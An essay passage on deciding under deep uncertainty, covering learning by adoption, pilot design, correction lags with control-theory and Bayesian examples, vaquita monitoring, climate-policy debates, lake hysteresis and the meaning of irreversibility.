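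| A conclusive laboratory test | Adopt fully below 0.25, otherwise wait for the test | Adopt fully below 0.15, otherwise wait for the test |

Even when only real-world use can reveal harm, the prospect of learning can be a reason to adopt less. A planner who cannot withdraw the technology and puts the chance of harm at 0.2 would adopt fully if learning were impossible, but has reason to hold back about a third if adoption can reveal harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument for general readers, is therefore too strong in concluding that there is "no reason to delay" in such cases.

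The case for adopting quickly also depends on detecting harm promptly. The model has no detection delay, so under full adoption a harmful technology always shows its harm before the second decision. Seeing no harm is therefore always evidence of safety, and after full adoption it is proof. If a harmful technology had only an even chance of showing its harm in time, even under full adoption, the limit for a planner who can withdraw would fall from 0.39 to 0.30. At one chance in ten it would be 0.26, barely above the limit for a planner who ignores learning. Early adoption would teach a planner little about whether a technology causes a disease that takes thirty years to develop.

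### The value of a partial test

Environmental economists encountered the same problem in the 1980s. The original work on quasi-option value assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Miller and Lad (1984) and Freeman (1984) showed that if the information comes only from development, it is best to develop at least a small part of the land. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything.

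A small amount of development rarely reveals what more would do. Felling a few trees, for example, tells foresters little about whether felling the rest would wipe out a species. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, therefore assume that information may arrive without any development, and that development raises the chance in proportion to the area developed. Their "testing value" is what a planner gains from being able to learn by developing as well as by waiting.

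In an invented example that fits their model, keeping a forest standing for a year costs 30 in lost income. After that, keeping it will turn out to be either 100 better or 200 worse than felling it, with equal chances. If no trees are felled, there is a 50% chance that news of which is true will arrive during the year. That chance rises steadily with the share of the forest felled, reaching 100% if all of it is felled.

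If the planner learned nothing from felling, keeping the forest would cost 30 for a one-in-four chance of gaining 100, and the planner would fell it all. Because the planner does learn from felling, it is better to fell only 60 per cent. This raises the chance of news to 80 per cent, so keeping the remaining trees costs 12 and brings an average gain of 16. The testing value is 4, and if the news is good, the planner can save two fifths of the forest that would otherwise have been felled.

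Being able to learn by felling can also lead to more felling. If keeping the forest cost only 10, a planner who could learn only by waiting would keep all of it, while one who could also learn by felling would cut down a fifth. A developer who defends a first phase as a test should therefore say what would happen without it, because the test helps protect the forest if the alternative is felling everything.

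Planners who use these formulas need to know how much they will learn from a trial, but often they don't. Elster points out in *The Possibility of Rational Politics* that deciding how much evidence to collect itself requires information, which people seldom have except in routine and repetitive choices. A company that has drilled two hundred wells knows roughly what it will learn from the next one, but the first country to try a new technology has no such experience to draw on.

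People learn about many technologies both by using them and by waiting, and some side effects appear only after wide use and a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that can scale a technology up but never down. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. They show that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets this speed limit at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts it as evidence comes in.

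It does no harm if the firm knows things that the regulator does not, because the firm likes risk more than society does, so any discovery that persuades it to go slower than the cap would persuade society too. Within the model's limits, this guarantee holds whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. It does not cover disagreement about the technology, because the regulator still needs a starting probability of harm, and under deep uncertainty the parties may not agree on one.

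### Does a small trial predict full-scale effects?

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that reformers should change society piece by piece and compare the results with what they expected. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes Popper's warning against reforms so large that the reformer cannot "disentangle causes and effects". If a government changes the fuel tax, the school leaving age and the rules on hiring in one year, and youth unemployment rises, nobody can tell which change caused the rise.

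Charles Lindblom gave similar advice in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) because officials cannot compare every policy against every value. Instead, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. The results of earlier steps help them predict the results of the next, and they can correct a mistake fairly quickly. People who disagree about ultimate aims can often still agree on the next step, which makes the method attractive under deep uncertainty.

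Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner objected in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979) that thresholds and delayed effects can make small steps misleading. A lake may absorb the fertiliser from nineteen farms without visible change and turn green with the twentieth, so officials could not have predicted the harm by watching the effects of the first nineteen. If a step takes ten years to show its effects, officials may have taken five more steps by then and will probably blame the latest one.

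A threshold for harm would also mislead the planner in Gans's model. Suppose the planner puts the chance of harm at 25 per cent, adopts halfway and sees no harm. By Gans's rule the chance falls to 14 per cent, and the planner adopts fully. But if the harm begins only above half adoption, the trial could not have revealed it, and the chance is still 25 per cent.

Elster considers incremental planning an inadequate answer to uncertainty, partly because a reform's local and short-term effects can differ from its global and long-term ones. A lone worker-owned firm in an economy of ordinary companies may fail because banks distrust it and its best staff can earn more elsewhere. Its failure would be weak evidence about an economy in which most firms were worker-owned. A pilot school's success can also mislead if it comes from attracting the region's best teachers, since the region's schools cannot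 all do that.

Gans argues that laboratory testing before release works well for medicines and building materials, because they behave much the same way outside the laboratory. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to what is released. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still alter how people behave once everyone uses it. A small real-world pilot has some of the same weakness, because most people around the participants still live under the old arrangement.

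Better design can catch some of these effects. Bruno Crépon and colleagues, in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), studied a programme that helped educated young people in France find work. They offered help to a larger share of job seekers in some areas than in others, and in some areas to nobody. Those offered help were more likely to find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of those who were not. A pilot that compared the two groups within one town would have counted some of that displacement as a benefit.

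Even where effects scale up in proportion, a pilot can be too small to reveal a rare harm. Suppose a product seriously injures one user in 10,000. About three quarters of pilots with 3,000 people would find no injuries, but a country with ten million users would have about a thousand. A pilot of that size that finds no injuries is therefore decent evidence against a common harm but very weak evidence against a rare one.

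*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of firms adopting AI, includes a useful test for pilots. A pilot beats waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs, and advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the lessons carry over to the full system. For public decisions, I think the second condition is usually harder to meet. Someone has to explain why the full-scale version should behave like the small one, and the pilot's results alone can't explain that.

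Econlib suggests that understanding of this kind may separate good incremental change from bad. The engineers who improved the Porsche 911 and the Apollo spacecraft through small refinements knew a great deal about how their machines worked. Piecemeal reform also produced American health insurance, which economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav want to replace entirely. Econlib accepts their account of how the system arose but not their remedy.

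People can also abuse the claim that we can learn only by acting. *The Increment* (2015), a historian's blog post, criticizes steps that supposedly "can only be properly discussed and evaluated after they've been taken". Nobody could object to such a step in time to prevent it. People who propose an experiment should be able to say beforehand which result would make them stop.

### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

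Aaron Wildavsky thought refusing to experiment was the greater danger. Soon after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". "Trial without error" is the demand that nobody try anything until they can be sure it will not go wrong. People discover many errors only by trying, so meeting that demand would mean giving up much of what they could learn.

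In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, Wildavsky compares two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means trying to prevent a danger before it appears, as when a government bans a medicine for fear of what it might do. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear, and a country has it if its industry can invent new medicines for new diseases. Wildavsky argues that anticipation is the better strategy only when people know what will go wrong, when, how badly and what to do about it, and then do it. Under deep uncertainty, they rarely know most of this.

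This is a strong argument for trials whose failures people can survive, but Wildavsky accepted that people cannot survive every failure. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, we would need to anticipate the difficulties from which we could not recover.

But some dangers are both impossible to foresee and impossible to recover from. A trial can help with these only if it is small enough for people to survive the worst error and large enough for that error to show. If the harm appears only above a threshold, any trial large enough to reveal it may be too large to survive.

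## Will the harm be seen in time?

A trial protects people only if someone notices the harm and corrects it before it becomes too large or too lasting to repair. The promise that "we could shut it down in a day" is therefore incomplete, because shutting something down is only one part of the correction lag, and often the shortest.

### The four parts of the correction lag

Suppose solvent from a factory starts leaking towards a town's wells. A laboratory finds it in the water after three years (detection). The council and the factory argue for a year about what to do (decision). Contractors take a year to dig out the soil (execution), and the groundwater takes another year to become clean (response of the system). The total lag is six years, only one of which is spent digging.

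Correction comes in time if

detection + decision + execution + response < time to the point of no return.

Both periods start when the harm starts. The point of no return is when no available correction can any longer prevent the serious damage. If the solvent takes eight years to reach a deep aquifer that nobody can clean, the town has two years to spare. If it takes five, the correction fails even if everyone does their job.

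Under deep uncertainty, the parties may not agree on any of these times. They can still agree that correction will come soon enough if the longest lag anyone finds plausible is shorter than the shortest plausible time to the point of no return. If the two ranges overlap, whether correction will come in time depends on odds that the parties dispute.

The climate responds to correction especially slowly. Parson and Karwat (2011) explain in *Sequential Climate Change Policy* that new policies change emissions gradually, because investments and habits take time to spread. Lower emissions then only slowly change the stock of greenhouse gas in the air, and the oceans delay the effect on temperature because they hold heat. Even extreme cuts may take decades to produce a discernible response. Governments could deal with each problem as it appeared if there were no delay, or write the whole plan today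 if there were no uncertainty. Because they face both, they have to start before they know enough and revise as they go.

A lag does the most damage when existing harm causes further harm. Suppose an invasive weed doubles its area every two years. In a six-year lag, one hectare becomes eight. Cutting two years from any part of the lag would halve the final area, whether a better survey or a faster council vote saved the time.

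Uncertainty about the growth rate makes this worse. If the weed might double every one, two or four years, one hectare could become 64, 8 or about 3 hectares by the end of the lag. If each rate is equally likely, the average is about 25 hectares, three times the result for the middle rate. A planner who uses only the best guess will therefore underestimate the average damage.

### Why stronger correction can make things worse

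A promise to make up for slow monitoring by reacting forcefully can backfire. Suppose a reservoir stands 100 centimetres above its target level, and the operator adjusts it each month using a reading that is two months old. If each adjustment removes a quarter of the excess shown on that reading, the water reaches its target in the fifth month, then falls about 14 centimetres too low before settling at the target.

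An operator who tries to remove the whole excess does far worse. The water reaches its target after one month, but the old readings still show it 100 centimetres too high, so the operator keeps lowering it until it is 200 centimetres too low. The operator then raises it too far, and by the eighth month it is 400 centimetres too high.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, gives a limit for corrections that people make continuously. Let *k* be the correction rate, as a share of the observed error per unit of time, and let *τ* be the age of the information. If the error would otherwise stay the same, correction makes it die away only when

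*kτ* < π/2, or about 1.57.

For the two reservoir operators, *kτ* is 0.5 and 2. (Monthly steps make the exact limit slightly lower, but both operators stay on the same side of it.)

At the limit, the water level swings up and down forever, and a full swing takes four times the delay. Each time the falling water passes its target, the operator sees a reading from a quarter of a swing earlier, when the level was at its highest. The operator therefore lowers the water hardest when it needs no correction, and the level falls as far below the target as it had risen above it. Beyond the limit, each swing is bigger than the last.

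A slightly longer delay can cross the limit. In an example from *Control Theory Tutorial*, the correction rate is 5. The system is stable with no delay or a delay of 0.25, where the product of rate and delay is 1.25, but unstable with a delay of 0.33, where the product is 1.65.

The limit applies to repeated adjustments made in proportion to an error, such as changes to a fishing quota, but not to a single decision to ban something. An operator can also make larger corrections than the formula allows if they account for water already released but not yet visible in the readings.

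Many harms grow if people leave them alone, and these are harder to control. Cook, in *Differential equation with a small delay*, discusses the type of equation that describes them, in which the speed of change depends on both the present size of something and its size some time ago. For a harm of size *x* that grows at rate *a* while people correct it at rate *k*, the equation is

speed of change now = *a* × (*x* now) − *k* × (*x* as it was *τ* ago).

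Simple proportional correction can stabilize such a harm only if *aτ* < 1. Here *τ* can stand for the whole correction lag, whether the delay comes from old readings or slow repairs. If the harm doubles every two years, *a* is about 0.35 a year, so the lag must be shorter than about 2.9 years. With a six-year lag, *aτ* is about 2.1, and no choice of *k* will stabilize the harm.

Suppose officials correct at the same rate as the harm grows, 0.35 a year, so that with fresh information the two would cancel. The harm is rising by 10 units a year. If the information is two years old, the reading is 20 units too low, which leaves 0.35 × 20, or about 7 units a year, uncorrected. That is less than 10, so the rise slows down. If the information is six years old, the reading is 60 units too low and 21 units a year go uncorrected, so the rise speeds up. With a lag that long, correcting more strongly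 would cause growing swings like those in the reservoir.

Even a delay short enough for correction to work leaves little room for error. With a two-year delay and a harm that doubles every two years, *k* must be between about 0.35 and 0.58 a year. Below that range the harm outgrows the correction, and above it the swings grow. Officials can cope with longer delays if they can predict the harm well, or if they respond to its trend as well as its size. But good predictions require a reliable model, which officials may not have under deep uncertainty.

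### How a species can nearly vanish before its decline is significant

Detection is often the hardest part of the lag to shorten, because small numbers fluctuate by chance. The standard example is the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in Mexico's Gulf of California. In *The Uses of Statistical Power in Conservation Biology* (1993), Barbara Taylor and Tim Gerrodette showed that statistical power, here the chance that a test will detect a real decline, falls as a population shrinks. They concluded that if officials waited for a statistically significant decline before strengthening protection, the vaquita would probably go extinct first.

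Suppose a population of 500 animals halves between two surveys, each with a standard error of 40 per cent. If biologists accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they have only about a 35 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant decline. For an 80 per cent chance, the population would have to fall to about 130. In practice it would have to fall even further, because fewer animals mean fewer sightings and so a larger error.

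The vaquita has since come close to extinction. Sea Shepherd, a marine conservation group, gives an estimate of about 567 animals for 1997. In the latest survey, in September 2025, observers saw between 7 and 10, including at least one mother and calf, according to Inside Climate News' *Rare Sightings of Critically Endangered Vaquita Spark Cautious Optimism*. Sea Shepherd notes that the 1997 figure is an estimate for the whole range, while the counts since 2019 are the minimum number of different animals seen in a much smaller area. The exact size of the decline is therefore uncertain, though it was clearly very large.

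NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency, reports that researchers estimated they had seen 7 to 15 vaquitas in 2019 and 5 to 13 in 2021. Both ranges overlap with the 2025 count, so it is still hard to tell whether the number of surviving vaquitas is rising, steady or falling.

Two measures from the same surveys can move in opposite directions. The IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group (2024) reports that vaquita sightings fell from 16 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, while acoustic encounters, recorded underwater, rose from 61 to 70. If the search effort was equal and the sightings were independent, chance alone would produce a fall in sightings at least this large about 11 per cent of the time. The fall would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if sightings had dropped to 7 or fewer.

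Accepting more false alarms would speed up detection. In the invented example, raising the accepted risk of a false alarm from 5 to 20 per cent raises the chance of detecting the halved population from 35 to about 67 per cent. This is worthwhile when a false alarm means losing a season's fishing and a missed alarm means losing a species. Anyone who sets a trigger, a measured value that requires a specified correction, has to make the same choice between more false alarms and more missed ones.

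Officials can also measure the cause of a harm instead of waiting for its effect. Gillnets, which hang in the water and entangle animals, are the main cause of vaquita deaths, according to EIA's *Mexico’s plan to slash vaquita porpoise protected habitat would be a disaster*. Nets are much easier to count than porpoises, and officials can treat a growing number of nets as a warning without first finding fewer vaquitas. This works only if people already know the cause, which they often don't with a new technology.

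### How much does silence prove?

Five years without reported harm is good evidence that a step is safe only if any harm would probably have been noticed and reported by then.

Suppose the chance that a new chemical is harmful starts at 20 per cent. A safe chemical never raises an alarm, while a harmful one has the same chance of raising one each year. If *q* is the chance that a harmful chemical would have stayed silent so far, Bayes's rule gives

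chance of harm after silence = 0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8).

| Average delay before a harmful chemical raises an alarm | Chance of silence for five years if it is harmful | Chance that it is harmful after five silent years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8% | 2% |
| 5 years | 37% | 8% |
| 20 years | 78% | 16% |
| 50 years | 90% | 18% |

Five years without any sign of harm are strong evidence of safety if harm takes two years on average to appear, but hardly any evidence if it takes fifty. If the chemical causes a disease that never appears within ten years of exposure, or if nobody is looking for harm, *q* is 1 and the chance of harm is still 20 per cent.

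People often don't know how long a harm would take to show. Suppose a chemical has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful and, if it is, the average delay before the harm is detected is equally likely to be 2 years or 20. After five years with no sign of harm, the chance that the chemical is harmful falls to about 10 per cent. But if it is harmful, the chance that the average delay is 20 years has risen from one half to about nine in ten. The five years mostly rule out harms that people would have caught early anyway. The harms that remain possible are mostly slow to detect, and the promise of later correction is weakest for these.

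### Weitzman and Nordhaus on mid-course correction

Two American economists, Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus, disagreed about whether governments would learn of extreme warming in time to respond. Weitzman had proposed a "dismal theorem" about risks with "fat tails", where the probability of an outcome falls unusually slowly as the outcome gets worse. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss from such a risk has no upper limit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails.

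Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem relies on a measure of welfare under which society would spend a large part of its income to avoid even a vanishingly small chance of zero consumption. He also argued that ice-core records seem to rule out a climate sensitivity above about 12°C, which is enough to keep the expected loss finite. Weitzman answered that a finite loss could still be enormous, and that its size would depend on details nobody could settle.

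If governments could find out how severe warming would be and then reverse it quickly, they would not need to know the odds of the worst outcomes today. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that such mid-course correction can work for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which leave the air quickly, but calls relying on it for carbon dioxide "an article of faith". About 70 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people add to the air remains after 10 years, 35 per cent after a century and 20 per cent after a thousand years.

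Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives figures for a world that stops all emissions once the carbon dioxide concentration peaks. Before industrialisation, the concentration was 280 parts per million. If it peaked at 800, it would still be about 650 after a century without emissions and about 500 after a thousand years. About 70 per cent of the excess would remain after a century, twice the share in the 2009 figures. The two percentages measure different things, because the oceans and plants have already absorbed part of the earlier emissions by the time the concentration peaks.

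Nordhaus argued in 2011 that if warming were going to be severe, measurements would show it within half a century, leaving time to bring concentrations down. His argument mainly concerns detection, but governments would also need time to agree on a response and carry it out. Weitzman's figures show that concentrations would fall slowly even if all emissions stopped at once. But the point of no return may also be far away. Weitzman accepts that warming of 10°C would probably take several centuries, though heat building up in the oceans could start irreversible releases of methane before then.

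The dispute therefore depends largely on how fast people can learn. Kelly and Tan (2013), in *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, estimate this by modelling a planner who observes the temperature each year, with random weather obscuring the trend, and updates beliefs about climate sensitivity by Bayes's rule. The planner takes 50 to 100 years to estimate the sensitivity to within 5 per cent, but can rule out very high values much sooner, because each year of moderate temperatures would be unlikely if the sensitivity were extreme. On average, the planner needs about 17 years to reject values more than 1.5°C above the current best estimate, at the 0.1 per cent significance level.

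This supports Nordhaus, but the average is low because the planner thinks a very high sensitivity is unlikely. The planner can rule out the extremes in about 8 years if the true sensitivity is moderate, but needs almost 50 if it is very high. Correction is most urgent in the second case, so someone who promises to correct course if warming proves extreme should use the longer time.

Kelly and Tan calculate that a planner who is uncertain of the sensitivity and will never learn it initially emits 38 per cent less than a planner who is certain of it. An uncertain planner who will learn emits about 19 per cent less, so the prospect of correction removes about half of the extra caution. If the true sensitivity is 5°C, the planner who learns brings emissions to within 1 per cent of the right level in 14 years. Emissions then have to stay slightly below that level until year 53 to make up for the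 early excess.

These times are probably too optimistic for real governments, because the planner in the model starts with the right kind of climate equation and changes policy without political delay. Actual learning also seems slower, since the estimated range for climate sensitivity has narrowed so little. Kelly and Tan add that people may learn about other dangers, such as the loss of ice sheets, at different speeds.

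### When new evidence misleads

These calculations assume that evidence moves beliefs towards the truth, even if slowly. In negative learning, new evidence instead moves beliefs away from the truth for a time. Parson and Karwat list both slow learning and negative learning among the unresolved problems for climate policies that governments revise as they go.

The chemical in the table shows how this can happen. Suppose it is harmful and the first alarm would come after 20 years on average, but scientists wrongly assume an average of 2 years. After five years without an alarm, they will lower their estimate of the chance of harm from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Although they have applied Bayes's rule correctly to accurate observations, they are now more confident and further from the truth, and another year without an alarm will increase their error.

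In the early 1980s, scientists lowered their estimates of how much industrial chemicals would deplete the ozone layer, because better measurements had improved their models. But the models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles over the poles. In 1985, British researchers reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that the models had not predicted.

I. J. Good's proof that free information cannot hurt does not rule this out, because it calculates the value of information using the agent's own probabilities. If the agent's model is wrong, more information can lead to a worse decision.

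Negative learning can also lengthen every part of the correction lag. Officials who believe a danger is shrinking may cut the monitoring budget, postpone a decision or lay off the repair crews. When later evidence shows they were wrong, they have to rebuild what they dismantled while the harm continues to grow. Before they relax controls in response to good news, they should ask which assumption the news depends on and whether anyone has tested that assumption separately.

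## What can be undone, and what stays lost?

Even if people notice a harm in time and respond at once, much of the damage may remain. A plant can go on spreading after nurseries stop selling it. Carbon dioxide stays in the air after a power station closes, and a lake can stay green after farmers cut back on fertiliser. Cleaning a town's wells thirty years late doesn't help the people who have already fallen ill. In each case the response leaves most of the harm in place, so the act-and-correct argument fails at its fourth premise.

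### When stopping is impossible or not enough

The weed described earlier doubles its area every two years, so workers have to destroy about 29 per cent of it every year just to stop it spreading. If a single campaign destroys 99 per cent of it, the plant will be back to its old area in about 13 years. Unless workers can find the last few plants, the cost of control will continue indefinitely.

Crops engineered to kill insects can cause a similar problem. Sunstein lists pest resistance among their possible irreversible harms. Farmers can stop planting the crop, but the resistant insects will go on breeding.

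When a pollutant builds up, people can stop emitting it, but the stock already there remains. Suppose the soil around a factory holds 100 tonnes of a chemical, the factory adds 10 tonnes a year, and 2 per cent of the stock breaks down each year. If the factory halves its emissions, the stock still grows by 3 tonnes a year. It stops growing only if the factory cuts emissions by at least 80 per cent.

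If the factory closes, half of the chemical will still be there after about 35 years. When yearly harm is proportional to the stock, the harm still to come after a complete stop is

today's yearly harm ÷ yearly rate of breakdown.

Here that is 1 ÷ 0.02, which equals the harm from 50 more years at today's level. All of it counts as residual loss unless someone can remove the chemical.

Carbon dioxide lasts longer still. Even removing it from the air would not immediately return the climate to its earlier state, according to a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues that Buhr and colleagues quote.

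### A lake that does not return the way it went

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as on the current pressure on it. In such a system, reducing the pressure to its level before the damage is not enough to undo the damage.

Shallow lakes are a standard example. Wagener (2013), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, describes how rain washes fertiliser off the fields, algae multiply, and the water plants die for lack of light. Without the plants, tiny animals that eat algae lose their hiding places, so fish eat more of them, and the mud stirs up more easily. The water becomes cloudier and stays too dark for the plants to grow back, even when farmers later use less fertiliser.

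Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, represent this with one equation:

d*s*/d*t* = *a* − *bs* + *s*²/(1 + *s*²).

Here *s* is the phosphorus in the water, *a* is the inflow from the fields, and *b* is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, mainly to the mud. The last term represents the feedbacks, which are weak in a clean lake and strong in a dirty one.

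Let *b* be 0.52, a case that Wagener plots, and let an inflow of 0.01 stand for one tonne a year. The table shows the level at which the phosphorus settles if farmers slowly increase the inflow to 8 tonnes a year and then slowly reduce it.

| Inflow (tonnes a year) | Phosphorus level as inflow rises | Phosphorus level as inflow falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 1.31 |
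| 7 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The lake collapses when the phosphorus inflow rises above about 7.4 tonnes, but it recovers only when the inflow falls below about 2.0 tonnes, 73 per cent lower. Cutting the inflow from 8 tonnes to 3 is painful for farmers and reduces the phosphorus in the lake by only about a fifth. Once the lake has cleared, they can go back to 7 tonnes.

The size of the necessary cut depends heavily on *b*. If *b* is 0.6, the inflow has to fall only 12 per cent below the point of collapse. If *b* is 0.49, the lake never recovers through cuts alone, because the phosphorus settles at 1.22 even with no inflow. A 6 per cent difference in *b*, between 0.52 and 0.49, therefore determines whether farmers can restore the lake by cutting back. Mäler and colleagues note that estimates of the model's parameters vary considerably from lake to lake, so officials may not know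 whether cuts alone can restore a lake until they try.

Even a planner who knew all the numbers would leave little room for error. In one of Mäler and colleagues' examples, with *b* at 0.6, the inflow that best balances farming against clean water is only about 2 per cent below the point of collapse. A small mistake could cause a large loss, followed by a long recovery.

The equation is very simple, but Janse, de Senerpont Domis and colleagues use a much more detailed model in *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* and also describe recovery as difficult, because the inflow often has to fall below the level that caused the collapse.

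A sudden shock may work where gradual cuts fail. Scheffer, Rinaldi and Mur suggest in *On the Dominance of Filamentous Blue-Green Algae in Shallow Lakes* that temporarily flushing a lake could be enough to get rid of one group of algae, which thrive in dim light and make the water dimmer. In the equation, with *b* at 0.52 and an inflow of 5 tonnes, the lake would clear if engineers flushed out 60 per cent of the phosphorus. Flushing out about 70 per cent would clear even the lake with *b* at 0.49, which is "irreversible" only if cutting the inflow is the only tool available. Flushing may work less well in real lakes, because the mud can release phosphorus again afterwards.

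### When someone else benefits from the repair

Suppose 200 families live by fishing on a lake. The lake's ecosystem collapses, and the families move away to look for other work. Forty years later the water is clear again, and the owners of new holiday homes enjoy it. An ecologist could truthfully report a full recovery, though the families got nothing back.

Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, considers projects that protect people today by moving risks to people not yet born. Its example is a proposal to close off the North Sea with two dams, one between France and England and one between Scotland and Norway. The dams would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas, and the sea behind them would gradually become a freshwater lake. The proposal's economic assessment leaves out the effects on marine life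 and local livelihoods. If a later generation regretted the dams and opened them, the salt water would return, but that would not compensate people who had lost their living from the sea in the meantime.

Repair can therefore remove a much larger share of the harm for some groups than for others. Anyone who claims that a repair would remove 80 per cent of a harm should say whose harm it would remove.

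### Is everything irreversible?

The philosopher Holmes Rolston proposed that we should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that we could not later reverse. One objection is that this rule gives no guidance because it forbids every option. In Sunstein's example, someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working can never get that afternoon back, but staying in bed would also have used it up. If "reversible" instead means that people could undo the change given unlimited time and energy, the rule forbids almost nothing.

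The objection is persuasive largely because it mixes up different meanings of "irreversible". Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense. In physics, nearly every real process is irreversible, including stirring milk into tea. Doctors who call a hearing loss irreversible mean that no treatment will restore the hearing. Economists usually mean that someone cannot recover the money they spent, as when a firm pays for an advertising campaign. The tennis example shows that everything is irreversible in something like the physicist's sense, but not that every illness is irreversible in the doctor's sense.

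Sunstein thinks environmentalists who warn of irreversible harm have one of two ideas in mind. One is option value, which he thinks fits climate change better. The other is that some losses are different in kind from anything people could receive in exchange, which fits the extinction of a species better. *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics* (Humphrey, 2001) also separates several meanings of irreversibility and examines the problems they raise. Humphrey has argued elsewhere that the strongest case for spending public money on preserving nature is that it is irreplaceable.

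Verbruggen offers the most practical reply to the objection. He defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore how well a system functions, and measures it by duration, cost and substitutes. By these measures, the tennis player has lost very little, because tomorrow afternoon will suit the work almost as well. An extinct species cannot be restored at any price and may have no substitute. A rule against irreversible harm can therefore forbid some things and permit others, if the people who write it specify how much cost and delay they will accept.

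But people can still disagree about whether a substitute is good enough. Verbruggen notes that the answer depends on how much someone values getting the same thing back rather than something that does the same job. A water company may be satisfied with a new wetland that filters as well as the old one, while a family whose ancestors are buried in the old one may not be, and more measurements will not settle their dispute.

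Not every irreversible loss is serious. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody wants special protection for wisdom teeth. In *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) asks why we worry about losing the Great Barrier Reef but much less about filling in a local pond, which might be just as hard to undo. He thinks the answer requires a view of what will be valuable to future generations. He also thinks we have a reason to avoid narrowing their options, because we don't know how they will choose to live. I think this is a reason to take more care, but not to save every pond.

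### A mining track after 44 years

In March 1979 the Ocean Minerals Company tested a mining machine on the floor of the Pacific, about 4,700 metres down. For four days it drove over the seabed collecting nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in metals such as cobalt and nickel, and disturbed about 0.4 square kilometres. *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* (Jones, Arias and colleagues, 2025) reports on a return visit in 2023, when researchers compared the tracks with undisturbed seabed about two kilometres away and with photographs from 1978.

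The tracks looked much as they had in 1979. The machine's propulsion screws had left furrows 20 to 80 centimetres deep, and sediment in this region builds up about 1.5 to 11.5 millimetres every thousand years. Even at the fastest rate, falling sediment alone would take about 17,000 years to fill the shallowest furrow.

Some life had come back. Small animals living in the sediment were nearly as numerous in the disturbed area as elsewhere. Xenophyophores, giant single-celled organisms that can grow to five centimetres across in a year or two, had settled even in the most visibly damaged places. The sediment the machine had stirred up was no longer obvious beside the tracks, and larger animals were more common there than on undisturbed seabed.

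But the strip where the machine had collected nodules always had fewer than 0.1 larger animals per square metre, compared with 0.33 on undisturbed seabed. Very few of the animals that live fixed in one place had returned. The two large sponges researchers saw there were growing on nodules the machine had apparently missed.

Whether the site has "recovered" therefore depends on what is measured. Jones and colleagues apply the word separately to each thing they measure, and warn that a full return may be impossible where the nodules are gone. Even the good result for small animals is uncertain, because the researchers could not tell exactly where every sample came from and had to group those from inside the track with those from up to 10 metres away.

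A commercial mine site might recover better or worse than the test site. Modern machines run on tracks that sink less deeply than the old screws, but they would probably leave fewer nodules behind. A single operation might also mine about 400 square kilometres a year for 20 years, or 20,000 times the area of the test, so animals would have much further to travel to recolonise the middle.

The test is a useful check on the promise to stop if something goes wrong, because the cause of the harm did stop, after four days. Stopping did not repair whatever was still missing 44 years later.

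### What delay can destroy

Waiting can also cause permanent losses, even when the decision to wait can be reversed. Suppose air pollution kills 200 people a year and a new rule would prevent those deaths. If a regulator spends five years gathering better evidence before adopting the rule, the delay will lead to 1,000 preventable deaths.

Delay can also push a system past a threshold. In the lake with *b* at 0.52, the water stays clear if farmers hold the inflow at 7 tonnes. If the council waits for proof of danger while the inflow rises to 8 tonnes, the farmers will later have to cut it by more than 6 tonnes to make the water clear again.

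Objections to delay should meet the same test of cost, time and substitutes as objections to action. If a government delays drilling for oil by five years, it loses the use of the oil during those years, and strictly speaking that loss is irreversible, but the oil is still in the ground. At a constant price and a 3 per cent discount rate, the delay costs about 14 per cent of the oil's value, so most of the value can still be recovered, while a lost life cannot.

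Often both options carry irreversible losses, as in climate policy. Sunstein adds that a country that burns less coal may rely more on nuclear power, which has its own lasting risks. Irreversibility alone can't settle such a choice, so people have to compare how large and how likely the losses are.

Sometimes decision-makers can reduce the permanent losses from both acting and waiting. Suppose a new medicine might save dying patients but might also destroy some people's hearing. During the trial, a regulator could allow it only for patients who would otherwise die before the results came in. Those patients would lose little by taking the risk, and everyone else would keep their hearing while doctors learned more.

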